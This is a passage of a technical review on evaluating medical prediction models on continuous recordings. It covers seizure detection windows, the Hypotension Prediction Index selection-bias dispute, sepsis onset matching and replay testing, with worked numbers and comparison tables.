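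Average accuracy across patients was 81% on both the balanced segments and the later test meant to represent continuous EEG, but average precision fell from 88% to 39%. The true drop is probably larger because Kartali and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each test patient, which a live system could not do for someone new. Also, judging from the published scores, seizures filled nearly half the windows for patient chb10, far more than in that patient's continuous recording.

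In the invented example, merging neighbouring positive windows would reduce the 432 false positives to 72 alerts if they came in runs of six, but only to about 410 if they were scattered at random. Merging matters more when windows overlap. If a new window starts every second, the day has 86,391 windows, and the same specificity gives about 4,300 false positives. A brief jolt to an electrode falls inside about ten of these windows and can make them all positive. Averaging neighbouring scores removes isolated errors but does little when a loose electrode produces the same error for an hour.

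The step between windows can also change which events the model finds. In *Importance of methodological choices in data manipulation for validating epileptic seizure detection*, Pale, Teijeiro and Atienza (2023) tried steps from 0.5 to 4 seconds with 4-second windows. Longer steps produced far fewer false positives. As the step grew, event-level precision rose and then fell, because the model had begun to miss more seizures.

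### Balanced subsets against whole recordings

Pale and colleagues also compared subsets of CHB-MIT with the complete dataset, in which seizures take up 0.32% of the time. They trained a separate random forest for each patient. In the balanced subset, each file had one seizure in the middle and an equal amount of randomly chosen seizure-free EEG around it. A second subset had ten times as much seizure-free EEG. Three further versions kept all the recordings but divided them into files differently, which changed how often the team retrained the model.

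Sensitivity by event was about 100% on the subsets and between 80% and 95% on the whole recordings. Part of this gap may have other causes, because the comparison changed the training and test data together, and the models for the whole recordings could train only on earlier files. In a separate test, training on later files as well raised the F1 score by 3 to 7%, which the team attributes to having more training data.

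The false-alarm rates differed in the opposite direction, with the subsets giving much higher estimates than the whole recordings. One reason is that models trained on so little seizure-free EEG learned less about what it looks like. Another is that the estimate scales a few minutes of data up to a full day. The average patient had 7.6 seizures of about a minute each, so a balanced subset contains only about seven minutes of seizure-free EEG. One false detection in that time gives an estimate of roughly 200 a day, and none gives an estimate of zero. Pale and colleagues conclude that nobody should estimate a false-alarm rate from a subset.

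Precision dropped sharply when the team retrained the model only after each new seizure, because many hours of new background could pass between seizures. It recovered when they retrained every one or four hours, but each update needs labels for the latest hours from the same patient, and few wards could supply those.

### Non-events missing from training

The 113,000 segments that Kartali and colleagues used include about 16 hours of seizure-free EEG out of roughly 980. They drew these segments at random, so any kind of signal could be selected. But a random draw can still miss rare non-events, as in Tsien's blood pressure data. An artefact that occupied one minute of the whole dataset would appear in about one segment on average, and might appear in none.

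Newborns' EEGs contain many signals that a detector can mistake for seizures. In *Validation of an automated seizure detection algorithm for term neonates*, common causes of false detections included breathing, pulse and sweat. Sweat produces large, roughly rhythmic waves several seconds long. The detector's output also rose in intermediate sleep, a phase between active and passive sleep when some babies' EEG becomes unusually rhythmic. Other causes listed in *In-depth performance analysis of an EEG based neonatal seizure detection algorithm* include sucking, loose electrodes, electronic equipment, and movement when someone pats or strokes the baby.

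*EEG-based neonatal seizure detection with Support Vector Machines* examines 277 false alarms from a detector set to produce about one an hour. Most came from ordinary background activity or from artefacts. The detector had no separate step for rejecting artefacts, so it relied on the examples in its non-seizure class to recognise them. More examples might have prevented some of these false alarms. Others probably came from signals too similar to seizures for any choice of training segments to separate them.

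In *Minimizing artifact-induced false-alarms for seizure detection in wearable EEG devices*, adding an artefact detector to a seizure detector reduced false alarms by up to 96%. This suggests that artefacts can account for most of a detector's false alarms, but it doesn't prove that the seizure detector's training set lacked artefacts.

New equipment can introduce artefacts that were absent from the training data, even if the training segments were well chosen. *Automated Epileptic Seizure Detection Based on Wearable ECG and PPG* trained a classifier on heart rates from ECG and also ran it on heart rates from photoplethysmography (PPG), which measures blood flow in the skin with light. False positives from the hospital ECG and the wearable ECG often coincided, as expected if real changes in heart rate caused them. False positives from PPG coincided with the others much less often, and the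 researchers suspect that movement caused them. Recordings at home might contain more artefacts, because the patients in the study were wired to hospital equipment that limited what they could do.

### Events at the edge of the window

If a team centres each event in its training segment, few windows in continuous data will show an event in that position. With a 60-second window that moves in 10-second steps, ten windows on average overlap a 40-second seizure, but only two contain all of it. A model that recognises only complete, centred seizures could raise an alert only after the seizure was over, and smoothing could lower the two high scores below the alert threshold. A convolutional network is less sensitive to position, but its final layers may still weight parts of the window differently.

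Short windows reduce the problem. Kartali and colleagues took their seizure segments only from inside seizures, so the model never trained on a window that was only partly seizure. With one-second windows that don't overlap, each seizure produces at most two such windows. The average detection delay was still about 9 seconds, probably partly because the scores were averaged over ten seconds. Pale and colleagues found that their models detected almost every seizure in the balanced subset, but not its whole duration. Blurred seizure boundaries or smoothing could also explain this. Neither team varied only the position of the event, so their results don't show how large its effect is.

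### Short events in long windows

A long window can dilute a short event. Suppose a model uses the average amplitude over the window, and amplitude doubles during a seizure. A seizure that fills a 60-second window raises the average by 100%, but one that lasts 5 seconds raises it by only 8%, which ordinary variation could hide. Neural networks don't have to average the signal this way, but they may also miss a short event if nearly all their positive training segments contained long ones.

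Long events also tend to supply more of the training data. Kartali and colleagues cut seizures into one-second segments with 80% overlap, so a 60-second seizure yields 296 segments and a 10-second seizure yields 46. Seizures in CHB-MIT last 59 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 65 seconds, so a few long ones can dominate what the model learns about seizures.

Processing after the model may also remove short events. Kartali and colleagues kept only detections of at least 10 seconds, which greatly reduced false positives. But all except one of patient chb06's seizures were shorter than that, and the team left this patient out of the averages. In a study of newborns summarised in *Current Status and Future Directions of Neuromonitoring With Emerging Technologies*, discarding all events shorter than 30 seconds would have removed 60% of the false detections but also 26% of the true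 ones. In a related study in the same review, the detectors found almost all seizures longer than a minute.

Very short windows can have the opposite fault. The model in *Detection of Brief Episodes of Atrial Fibrillation* classified very short ECG segments. On one of the test databases, most of the total duration it marked as atrial fibrillation was correct, but it also produced many brief false episodes, so its precision was high by duration and low by episode. Teams need to choose the window length by testing on continuous recordings, as the SickKids team did.

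### Rescaling with information from the future

The effect of rescaling a signal by its mean and standard deviation depends on which stretch of the signal they are calculated from. In the invented example below, the EEG has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 microvolts in the background and 100 microvolts during a seizure.

| Signal used for rescaling | Its standard deviation (microvolts) | Background after rescaling | Seizure after rescaling |
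| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-minute clip, half of it seizure | 72 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| One-hour recording with one minute of seizure | 24 | 0.85 | 4.2 |
| Preceding ten minutes, no seizure | 20 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Preceding ten minutes, half of it seizure | 72 | 0.28 | 1.4 |

A model trained on the two-minute clips could separate the classes well with a boundary at 0.8. In live use, however, software can rescale the signal using only past data. After ten quiet minutes, ordinary background has a value of 1.0, so the model would flag it continuously. A model trained on signals rescaled by ten quiet minutes may instead miss seizures. If seizures fill half of the preceding ten minutes, the next seizure's value falls from 5.0 to 1.4. Rescaling with only past data, as Nagaraj and colleagues do, makes training and use consistent but does not prevent this drop.

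Kartali and colleagues rescaled each channel in both the training and test recordings by its mean and standard deviation over the whole session. A live system doesn't have the whole session yet, so their results don't reflect any performance it would lose as a result. Pale and colleagues used a zero-phase filter, which also needs later signal because it usually avoids shifting waves in time by running over the signal forwards and then backwards. A live system has to use a different filter or wait for that signal. Neither team measured how adapting its method for live use would affect performance.

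### Telling selection from other causes

Testing a model on a new patient can cause the same false alarms and missed events as poorly selected segments. When Pale and colleagues trained on the balanced subset but tested on a patient whose data they had left out, the models worked very well for some patients, but for others they produced many false positives or found almost no seizures. The test files were balanced too, so continuous recording can't explain that difference.

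Testing a model on segments from a second hospital may not reveal a selection problem. Dockès and colleagues point out that independently collected datasets may share the same biases, for example if severely ill patients are hard to recruit everywhere. If both hospitals discard noisy signal, a model can do well on segments from each and still fail on their wards. To find out why performance drops, a team can test the model on held-out segments and continuous recordings from the original patients, then on both types of data from new patients. A drop from segments to recordings in the same patients suggests selection or processing, while a drop from old to new patients on similar segments suggests differences between people, hospitals or devices.

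| Symptom on continuous recordings | Likely cause | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision falls, but sensitivity and specificity hold | Lower base rate | Recalculate precision from sensitivity, specificity and the true base rate |
| False alarms during movement, feeding, care or electrode faults | Few or no such non-events in training | Review a random sample of false alarms and note what caused each |
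| False alarms mainly in certain phases of sleep | Too little sleep in the non-event segments | Compare false-alarm rates by sleep phase |
| False alarms in the minutes after an event | Gap around events in the training data, or an event that outlasts its label | Ask an expert to review those minutes without seeing the model's output |
| Alerts come late or cover only part of an event | Centred events in training, or heavy smoothing | Slide the window across known events and plot the raw and smoothed scores |
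| The model finds long events but misses short ones | Long windows, few short events in training, or a minimum-duration rule | Report sensitivity by event length, before and after the rule |
| Many very short false events | Short windows with little smoothing | Compare precision by duration and by event |
| Scores drift up or down for hours, or drop after a large event | Rescaling that differs between training and use | Score the same windows with both methods of rescaling |
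| Scores follow the device or ward more than the patient's condition | A shortcut learned from the way the team collected the segments | Compare scores across devices for patients with the same condition |
| Errors concentrate in new patients, on segments as well | Differences between patients, hospitals or devices | Score similar segments from old and new patients |

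## Choosing prediction times for early-warning models

Labeling a training example for an early-warning model requires knowing what happened after the moment of prediction, which stored recordings show. Many teams also use this later information to decide which moments to include, for example by taking one moment five minutes before each event and another from the middle of a long quiet period. But a bedside monitor has to make predictions before anyone knows what will happen next, including at moments that lead to neither a clear event nor a quiet period.

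Researchers have examined the consequences most closely for low blood pressure during surgery and for sepsis.

### The Hypotension Prediction Index

The Hypotension Prediction Index is commercial software from Edwards Lifesciences that warns anaesthetists of low blood pressure before it occurs. It uses the waveform from an arterial line to calculate a number from 0 to 100, where a higher number means hypotension is more likely to follow. The monitor sounds an alert at 85. Hypotension here is a mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average pressure over a heartbeat, that stays below 65 mmHg for at least one minute.

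In 2018, Hatib and colleagues described how they developed the index. They used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. They started with 3,022 features of the waveform and more than 2.6 million combinations of them, and kept 23. They trained the index on 1,334 patient records and tested it on another 204, according to *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics in Perioperative Care* (Wijeysundera, McIsaac and London, 2022), an editorial on the dispute that followed.

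For the positive examples, Hatib and colleagues took the sample recorded 5, 10 or 15 minutes before each hypotensive event. For the negatives, they took the middle sample from 30-minute stretches in which MAP stayed above 75 mmHg, at least 20 minutes away from any hypotensive event.

Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, pointed out that under these rules a positive sample could have any MAP, but a negative sample always had a MAP above 75 mmHg. Every sample below 75 mmHg was therefore positive, in both the training and test data.

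Suppose there are 1,000 moments at which a patient's MAP is 72 mmHg, and hypotension follows 100 of them, so the true risk at 72 mmHg is 10%. The team drops the other 900 moments because 72 is below the limit of 75 for negatives. All the remaining moments at 72 mmHg precede hypotension, so the risk in the training data is 100%. Correcting for the base rate can't undo this, because non-events at 72 mmHg had no chance of being selected.

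The rules also removed some moments with higher pressure. If a patient's MAP is 80 mmHg, dips to 70 ten minutes later and then recovers, the patient never has hypotension, but the rules exclude the moment at 80 because it isn't in the middle of a quiet stretch. The data therefore leave out outcomes between 65 and 75 mmHg, often called the grey zone, and low starting pressures that weren't followed by hypotension, although both occur during live monitoring.

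### What the selection does to test results

In the 2018 test, the index had an AUC of 0.95 for hypotension five minutes ahead. Enevoldsen and Vistisen were suspicious of the shape of the published curve, which plots sensitivity against specificity at every threshold. At one threshold, the index would detect more than 60% of hypotensive events in advance with a specificity of about 100%, meaning almost no false alarms. This is hard to believe in an operating theatre, where blood loss, the surgeon's movements and the anaesthetic can all lower blood pressure, as Wijeysundera and colleagues note.

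To show that the selection could produce such a curve, Enevoldsen and Vistisen simulated MAP values for both classes from normal distributions, with a lower average before hypotension. They then removed all negatives below 75 mmHg. The AUC of the current MAP rose from 0.75 to 0.93, even though the simulated patients were no easier to predict. About 70% of the positives were below 75 mmHg, and with no negatives left in that range, each of these positives ranked correctly against every negative. The specificity of a 75 mmHg threshold rose from about 70% to 100%, while its sensitivity stayed at about 70%.

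The simulation used only MAP because the index's formula is secret, so Wijeysundera and colleagues say the simulation can't prove that the published results for the index are biased. They also cite a study of real patients, in which Jacquet-Lagrèze and colleagues predicted hypotension by extending a straight line through two successive MAP readings. Restricting the negatives in the same way as the 2018 study raised the AUC of this simple method from 0.69 to 0.88.

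By 2022, other researchers had published eight more validation studies of the index. Enevoldsen and Vistisen found the same selection in three of them, and similarly shaped curves in three others that did not explain how they chose their negatives. Ranucci and colleagues had avoided the problem by sampling 5 to 7 minutes before both events and non-events, and their AUC was 0.768. Selection may not explain the whole gap between 0.768 and 0.95, since Ranucci's study had only 77 hypotensive events and included only heart and vascular surgery.

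Biased selection less easily explains a result from Davies and colleagues, with Vistisen as a co-author, who reported AUCs of 0.926 for the index and 0.807 for the current MAP. If both came from the same biased selection, the MAP curve should have the same odd shape as the index curve, but it does not. Enevoldsen and Vistisen could not find the reason in the published methods.

Positive predictive values from such studies are even harder to interpret. The 2018 study reported 93.2% for index values above 39, while Ranucci and colleagues reported 12.6% for values above 85. In both studies, the researchers' sampling determined the proportion of events in the data, so neither figure is the chance that a monitored patient will develop hypotension after an alert.

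### The index compared with blood pressure alone

If the Hypotension Prediction Index learned mainly that a mean arterial pressure (MAP) below 75 mmHg leads to hypotension, it should behave much like a pressure alarm set near that level. Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues tested this in 100 patients during non-cardiac surgery (*Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension*, 2024). An alarm set at a MAP of 73 mmHg agreed with the index's default alarm 97% of the time.

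The 97% agreement is limited evidence that the two alarms perform similarly, because both are silent whenever the pressure is comfortably high. The measures of prediction are stronger evidence. For hypotension within five minutes, the AUC was 0.89 for the index and 0.88 for the current MAP. The positive predictive value was 31.9% for the index alarm and 32.9% for an alarm at 72 mmHg. The recent change in MAP, the only comparison in the 2018 study, had an AUC of just 0.66, so outperforming it is weak evidence of the index's value.

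The review *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* reports a rank correlation of 0.99 between the index and simultaneous MAP in a study of 100 surgical patients. It calls this the "mirror effect". It also says the developers originally used information about the outcome to choose the inputs, which it describes as data leakage.

The selection may not have caused the close match. Hypotension is by definition a low MAP, so a model trained on unselected moments might also rely mostly on the current MAP. Testing this would require retraining the model with the negatives below 75 mmHg put back and checking whether the other 22 features then added anything. Either way, the comparison suggests that the index adds little to the MAP already shown on the monitor.

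*The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) compared the alerts that staff would receive from each. It used about 350 hours of recordings from 91 patients, with 448 hypotensive events. The anaesthetists did not see the index during surgery. An alert counted as correct only if it stayed on until hypotension began.

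| Alert | Positive predictive value | Average warning when correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Index at 85 or above for 40 seconds (pop-up) | 55.6% | 2.6 minutes |
| Index at 85 or above (immediate) | 30.6% | 2.4 minutes |
| MAP below 70 mmHg | 32.1% | 1.8 minutes |
| MAP below 72 mmHg | 27.3% | 2.2 minutes |
| MAP below 75 mmHg | 20.5% | 3.5 minutes |

None of these alerts missed more than about 3% of events. The pop-up looks much better than the pressure alarms, but the immediate alert from the same index does not. The difference comes from the pop-up's requirement that the alert last 40 seconds. When Rellum and colleagues applied the same requirement to MAP, MAP performed about as well as the pop-up. They caution that only a prospective trial could establish whether the two are equivalent in practice.

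### The case for the index

Hatib and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism in their 2018 paper. According to Enevoldsen and Vistisen, they accepted that their analysis did not count false alarms followed by a pressure in the grey zone, but argued that this was not an important limitation and that such alarms could even be useful. The argument has some merit, because 65 mmHg is a cutoff on a continuous scale and an anaesthetist may well want to know that a patient is heading for 67.

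However, treating such a patient carries risks. A later review of the index argued that these alarms could lead to overtreatment, and in one trial the patients treated with its help spent more time with high blood pressure. The argument for excluding grey-zone outcomes may justify leaving out patients whose pressure ended up at 67 mmHg, but it does not justify leaving out those who were at 72 and then recovered to 85, whom the selection also removed. Enevoldsen and Vistisen would accept an additional analysis that excludes grey-zone outcomes, as long as it doesn't limit the pressure at the time of prediction.

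Supporters can also point to analyses that start from the alert and look forward in time. *A comparison between invasive and noninvasive measurement of the Hypotension Prediction Index* describes the usual rules, which count an alert as correct if hypotension follows within 20 minutes and false otherwise. This is much closer to live use, because the alert determines which moment is evaluated. One such study reported a positive predictive value of 80% at the default threshold of 85. That is far above the 31% for immediate alerts in Rellum and colleagues' study, but the two figures measure different things. A 20-minute window gives hypotension more time to occur, and the alert may stop before it does. The study that reported 80% also didn't compare the index with MAP, which might have done equally well under the same rules.

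More recent validation studies have again reported high accuracy. *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Hypotension* reports an AUC of 0.94 in 282 patients who were breathing without a ventilator, most of them in intensive care, and concludes that the index predicts hypotension reliably. The review that describes the mirror effect also cites a meta-analysis with a pooled AUC of 0.89. Pooling makes an estimate more precise but can't remove a bias that the studies share.

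The best evidence for the index comes from randomised trials, which don't depend on how anyone selected test moments. Of the four trials available in 2022, three (267 patients in total) found less hypotension when staff used the index. The fourth and largest (214 patients) found no difference. Rellum and colleagues consider the results favourable overall, as long as staff acted on enough alerts.

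These trials compared the index with usual care, so they tested earlier alerts, treatment instructions and closer attention together. Enevoldsen and Vistisen suggest that a MAP alarm at 75 mmHg might achieve the same. That is uncertain, since extra alarms for low systolic pressure had no effect on hypotension in a trial of 1,598 patients. But those alarms sounded only after the pressure had fallen below the limit, whereas an alarm at 75 mmHg would come earlier. A trial comparing the index with such an alarm would test their suggestion directly.

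Vistisen and Enevoldsen returned to the dispute in *CON* (2024), a position paper noting that an erratum had since retracted the main conclusion of one published validation study. They called for the index to be validated again or completely redeveloped, with a MAP alarm between 70 and 75 mmHg as the standard to beat. Wijeysundera and colleagues had taken a milder view, that anaesthetists could reasonably continue to use the index if they expected more false alarms than the published accuracy implied.

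### Treated patients and pressure that is already low

A new test of the index, or of any hypotension model, has to account for treatment. If an anaesthetist sees the pressure falling and gives a drug, hypotension may never occur, and a correct warning then counts as a false alarm. Researchers often exclude such moments. Rellum and colleagues had no record of the drugs, so they assumed that staff had intervened whenever a MAP below 70 mmHg rose by at least 5 mmHg in 20 seconds or 8 mmHg in two minutes. But some patients may recover that quickly without help. Excluding those recoveries removes real false alarms, so the positive predictive values in the table may be somewhat too high. The comparison between the index and MAP is less affected, because the same rule applied to both.

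*Methodological insights on building and evaluating models for early warning of hypotension* (2025), a preprint, tests the effect of excluding segments with a medical intervention and segments in which the patient already has hypotension at the time of prediction. It compares models trained and tested with and without these segments, using data from cardiac and non-cardiac surgery. When the models made predictions at regular intervals, the choice of test segments changed which model performed best. Removing segments with interventions from the training data improved performance, while removing those with ongoing hypotension made no difference. The preprint recommends training without intervention segments and testing without either kind.

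Software can exclude moments when MAP is already below 65 mmHg, because it can read the current pressure and withhold the alert. It can't exclude moments that precede treatment, because it has no way to detect that the anaesthetist will give a drug four minutes later. Staff also treat the patients who look worst, so removing treated moments mostly removes low and falling pressures, much as the 2018 rules did. A team that excludes treated moments should also report the result with them included. The result without them estimates how well the model predicts untreated hypotension, while the result with them is closer to what staff would see on the monitor.

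### Why sampling backwards from the event misleads

The limit of 75 mmHg was an unusual mistake, but the case-control design behind it is common. Researchers first pick people with and without an outcome, then look back at what came before. In *Temporal bias in case-control design*, Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021) explain why this can fail for prediction even if the people are suitably chosen. A disease or a fall in blood pressure develops over time, and data taken a fixed time before the event show only one point in that development. A clinician sees patients at every point, without knowing how far away the event is. Yuan and colleagues call the resulting distortion temporal bias.

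One demonstration compared two ways of choosing prediction times for models that predict childbirth from insurance records. Childbirth was chosen as an extreme example because the signs of pregnancy appear at a known time. The data covered 30,000 women who gave birth in 2015 and 30,000 of similar age and location who did not. In the case-control version, the models received one month of records from three months before the birth, or before a matched date for the other women. In the alternative version, the models received every woman's records from January and had to predict whether she would give birth later that year.

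Models trained and tested on the case-control data did best, but the same models did much worse on the January records. Many women who gave birth between October and December had few or no signs of pregnancy in January, and the models predicted with high confidence that they would not give birth. Models trained on January records had intermediate results and made less confident predictions for these women, which was appropriate given how little the records contained.

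A more powerful model did not help. A recurrent neural network, which reads the records in sequence, outperformed logistic regression in the case-control test, a task that no clinician faces, but did worse with the January records.

The size of the problem depends on how the signal changes before the event. A genetic variant is the same ten years before a heart attack as on the day, so the time of measurement doesn't matter, but blood pressure can change within minutes. A model trained only on samples from 5, 10 or 15 minutes before hypotension has no positive examples from 3 minutes before, when the signs may be stronger. Its training also doesn't establish the correct output for a patient who will become hypotensive in 40 minutes.

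Yuan and colleagues suggest three remedies. Researchers can look back by a random length of time, provided the range covers the whole development of the disease. They can take several windows from each patient and weight them by how common they are. Or they can start from a date that does not depend on the outcome, such as admission or the first of January. Only the last remedy gives a starting point that a live system can identify in real time.

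### A patient without sepsis has no onset

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Researchers usually set its onset time afterwards, from records of suspected infection and a worsening score for organ function. They can then test whether a model would have flagged the patient six hours earlier. But a patient who never develops sepsis has no onset time to count back from, so researchers have to choose an arbitrary prediction time.

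In *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, Moor, Rieck and colleagues (2021) reviewed ways to assign an onset time to control patients, which they call onset matching. Suppose a patient with sepsis had an onset 30 hours into a 40-hour stay, and a control patient without sepsis stayed for 80 hours. Absolute matching gives the control patient an onset at 30 hours. Relative matching uses the same fraction of the stay, three quarters, and gives 60 hours. Random matching can give almost any time. Teams that don't match onsets usually use the end of the stay, at 80 hours.

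Using the end of the stay as the prediction time for patients without sepsis makes the task too easy. Hospitals discharge patients from intensive care when they are stable, so the model has to distinguish people about to develop sepsis from people about to leave. Moor and colleagues describe one research group whose model performed drastically worse when the group replaced discharge times with relative matching. Random matching can also mislead, since real onsets are not spread evenly over a stay. Of the 22 studies in the review, 16 gave no details on how they matched onsets, so readers can't tell how hard the task was.

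Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021), in *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, measured how much the choice of prediction times affects the results. They used 19,976 admissions to general wards at a Danish hospital, 6.25% of them with sepsis, and trained five types of model on each of four versions of the data. In the "fixed time to onset" version, the models made one prediction 12 hours before onset, or 12 hours before a random time for controls. In the "sliding window" version, they predicted every six hours whether sepsis would begin within the next 12 hours. The third version used the same schedule but started only once a patient's organ function score rose above zero. In the fourth, "on clinical demand", the models made a prediction whenever staff recorded an early warning score.

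| Prediction times | Positives to negatives | Best AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed time to onset | 1 to 15 | 0.906 |
| Sliding window | 1 to 750 | 0.756 |
| Sliding window after the first sign of organ trouble | 1 to 483 | 0.747 |
| On clinical demand | 1 to 244 | 0.779 |

Predicting at a fixed time before onset looks best by a wide margin, but clinicians could not use the model as tested because its prediction time depends on an onset that has not yet happened. The model also predicted a higher risk of sepsis when blood oxygen was high, which is medically wrong. Lauritsen and colleagues suspect that the choice of prediction times introduced this false association.

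The table overstates the difference in one respect, because the best model is not the same type in every row. A model made of many randomised decision trees fell from 0.906 with fixed times to 0.566 with sliding windows, but logistic regression only from 0.752 to 0.703. The tree model is more flexible and may have learned more of the accidental differences between the sepsis and control samples. Lauritsen and colleagues changed the training and test data together, so their results don't show how much of each drop comes from a worse model and how much from a harder test.

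### One sepsis model, three evaluations

*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects by keeping the trained models fixed and changing only the test. The main models were convolutional networks that made hourly estimates of each patient's risk of sepsis in the next six hours. The researchers trained them on MIMIC-IV, a public US dataset, and tested them on held-out MIMIC-IV patients and on BerlinICU, which contains 40,132 stays in eight German intensive care units, 10.3% of them with sepsis.

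Let f(t) be the model's score at hour t, τ the onset or invented onset, and h the horizon, here six hours. The three evaluations use different scores from the same patient:

- Fixed horizon uses one score, f(τ − h).
- Peak score uses the highest f(t) at any time before τ.
- Continuous evaluation uses every hourly f(t) before τ. For a patient with sepsis, the label is 1 in the last h hours before onset and 0 before that. For a control patient, it is always 0.

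Continuous evaluation is the testing counterpart of the sliding window. On BerlinICU, without onset matching, it gave an AUC of 0.67. The peak score gave a similar AUC, and the fixed horizon gave 0.61. On MIMIC-IV, continuous evaluation gave an AUC of 0.84, and the fixed horizon gave a slightly higher one.

Fixed-horizon evaluation uses future information to select test times, and on BerlinICU this lowered the model's score. The bias therefore has no fixed direction, so readers cannot correct a published score simply by lowering it. One likely reason for the lower score on BerlinICU is that fixed-horizon evaluation tests the model only at six hours before onset, while continuous evaluation also includes later hours, when sepsis is usually easier to recognise. Easy controls can raise the score, and the balance between these two effects may vary between hospitals.

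Moving to a new hospital changed the AUC more than the choice of evaluation did. Under continuous evaluation, the AUC was 0.17 lower on BerlinICU than on MIMIC-IV, while the difference between continuous and fixed horizon evaluation on BerlinICU was 0.06. Differences in patients, treatment and record-keeping could have contributed to the 0.17 drop. The labels could also have contributed, because BerlinICU had no laboratory cultures and the researchers inferred suspected infection from at least three days of antibiotics.

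Onset matching also had different effects in the two datasets:

| Evaluation | Change in AUC with matching, MIMIC-IV | Change in AUC with matching, BerlinICU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed horizon | −0.14 | Little change |
| Continuous | −0.06 | Little change |
| Peak score | +0.04 | +0.08 |

Matching improves the model's measured performance on peak scores because longer recordings give a patient's score more chances to cross the alert threshold. Suppose a healthy patient's score has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold in any hour, independently of other hours. The chance of at least one crossing is 21% over 24 hours and 70% over 120 hours. Without matching, the controls have longer recordings than the patients with sepsis, whose recordings stop at onset, so the controls are more likely to reach a high score and the model looks worse than it is. Do and colleagues therefore consider matching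 essential for this evaluation.

For continuous evaluation, they prefer not to match at all, because a real system monitors patients until discharge. The hours before discharge are still too easy, as warned earlier, but they count for less here. In a fixed horizon test without matching, the hour shortly before discharge is the only one from each control patient, whereas in continuous evaluation it is one of many, as it would be on the ward. The smaller change with matching on MIMIC-IV, 0.06 against 0.14, fits this explanation.

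The AUC does not measure workload, even when prediction times are chosen realistically. At a threshold that gave 80% sensitivity on BerlinICU, the model raised 0.55 alarms an hour for patients without sepsis, or about 13 a day. Silencing a patient's alarms for four hours after each alarm reduced this to 0.14 an hour, or just over three a day. On MIMIC-IV, silencing reduced alarms from about six a day to one or two. A positive predictive value based on peak scores would not show this burden, because it counts each patient once, however many alarms they set off.

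### Prediction times that a live system could choose

A team choosing prediction times for training or testing can check whether bedside software could have chosen the same times from the information available then. The labels can still come from later data. Many common selection rules fail this check but have a close equivalent that passes.

| How the team picks the moment | Could a live system do this? | Version for live use |
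| --- | --- | --- |
| Five minutes before hypotension | No | Every minute, with a label for hypotension in the next five minutes |
| The middle of a 30-minute stretch above 75 mmHg | No | Every minute, whatever the pressure does later |
| Six hours before discharge, for patients without sepsis | No | Every hour of the stay |
| Any time in an admission that lasts at least 24 hours | No | From 24 hours after admission onwards |
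| Any time when MAP is not already below 65 mmHg | Yes | The same |
| Each time staff record vital signs | Yes | The same |

Lauritsen and colleagues excluded admissions shorter than 24 hours or longer than 50 days, and acknowledge that nobody could do this in advance. The 24-hour rule is easy to overlook because it selects patients rather than prediction times. Waiting until the 24th hour to make a prediction gives the model the same amount of data without requiring anyone to know when the patient will leave.

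Models can make predictions when staff assess a patient instead of at fixed intervals. In the Danish data, about 37% of heart rates were missing when models made predictions every six hours, but none were missing when predictions were timed to staff assessments. Making fewer predictions also leaves fewer chances for a false alarm. The drawback is that staff assess patients more often when they are worried, so a model that waits for an assessment may help least with patients nobody is worried about.

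A live system also needs a rule for when to stop making predictions. Sepsis evaluations usually end at onset, but researchers determine onset later, so a live system could not stop there and would continue to raise alarms. A team can end the evaluation at an event that is observable when it happens, such as the first dose of antibiotics, and report any alarms between onset and that event separately.

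Grey-zone outcomes should stay in the data. If the target is a MAP below 65 mmHg, a patient whose MAP falls only to 67 is a negative. A team that considers alarms for such patients useful can report what share of its false alarms were followed by a MAP between 65 and 75 mmHg. The team has to leave out prediction times with no known outcome, for example when a recording ends eight minutes into a 15-minute horizon. It should report how many there were, especially if patients tend to leave the monitor because they have recovered or deteriorated.

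Every test should also evaluate a simple baseline, such as the current MAP for hypotension, at exactly the same times as the model. A flawed choice of times can make both the model and the baseline look good, as in the simulation, but a model that barely beats the current reading adds little, whatever its AUC.

These rules are strictest for test data. A team may have good reasons to train on fewer non-event times, and it can draw them at random from all the eligible ones, whatever the signal looks like. This changes only the base rate, which the team can correct later if it records the fraction it kept. Enevoldsen and Vistisen accept that case-control sampling can be useful in development, and training without treated moments helped in the French preprint. Only a test at times chosen without regard to outcome can show whether such a shortcut has done any harm.

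## Testing a model on stored continuous recordings

A replay test uses every moment of a patient's stay, so the team doesn't have to pick test times. The team runs the finished model over stored recordings as if the signal were arriving live, then compares the alerts with the events that experts marked. This needs no new patients and puts nobody at risk. But the team must make many small decisions about data, processing and counting, and a careless one can make the test as easy as a test on selected segments.

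### Running the replay

1. Set aside whole patients and whole stays. A model can do well on a patient it trained on and badly on the next. Peng, Hobley and colleagues (2026), in *Actionwave*, a set of prediction tests on signals from intensive care, surgery and emergency departments, keep all of a patient's visits, operations and windows on the same side of the split. Each stay should run from its first hour to its last, and stays without an event belong in the test too, because they can also produce false alarms. The exception is a model built for one patient, which Dan and colleagues test only on recordings made after its training data.

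2. Keep the artefacts and gaps. If the live software will skip signal from a loose electrode, the replay should skip it by the same rule, and an event in a skipped stretch counts as missed. The team should also report how many hours the model skipped, since a model that ignores half the night will raise few false alarms. Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection*, ran a competition on 4,360 hours of EEG with a similarly strict rule: if an algorithm returned no output for a recording, they scored it as having found no seizures there.

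3. Process the signal with past data only. This applies to filters, rescaling and smoothing, and any constants learned from data should come from the training patients. A simple check is to cut a recording off at some moment, run the software again and compare the alerts before the cut. If any of them change, the software was using later signal. Smoothing may wait for later windows, as long as the alert carries the time at which the last of them arrived. With the SickKids method and 60-second windows, that is at least a minute after the moment in question.

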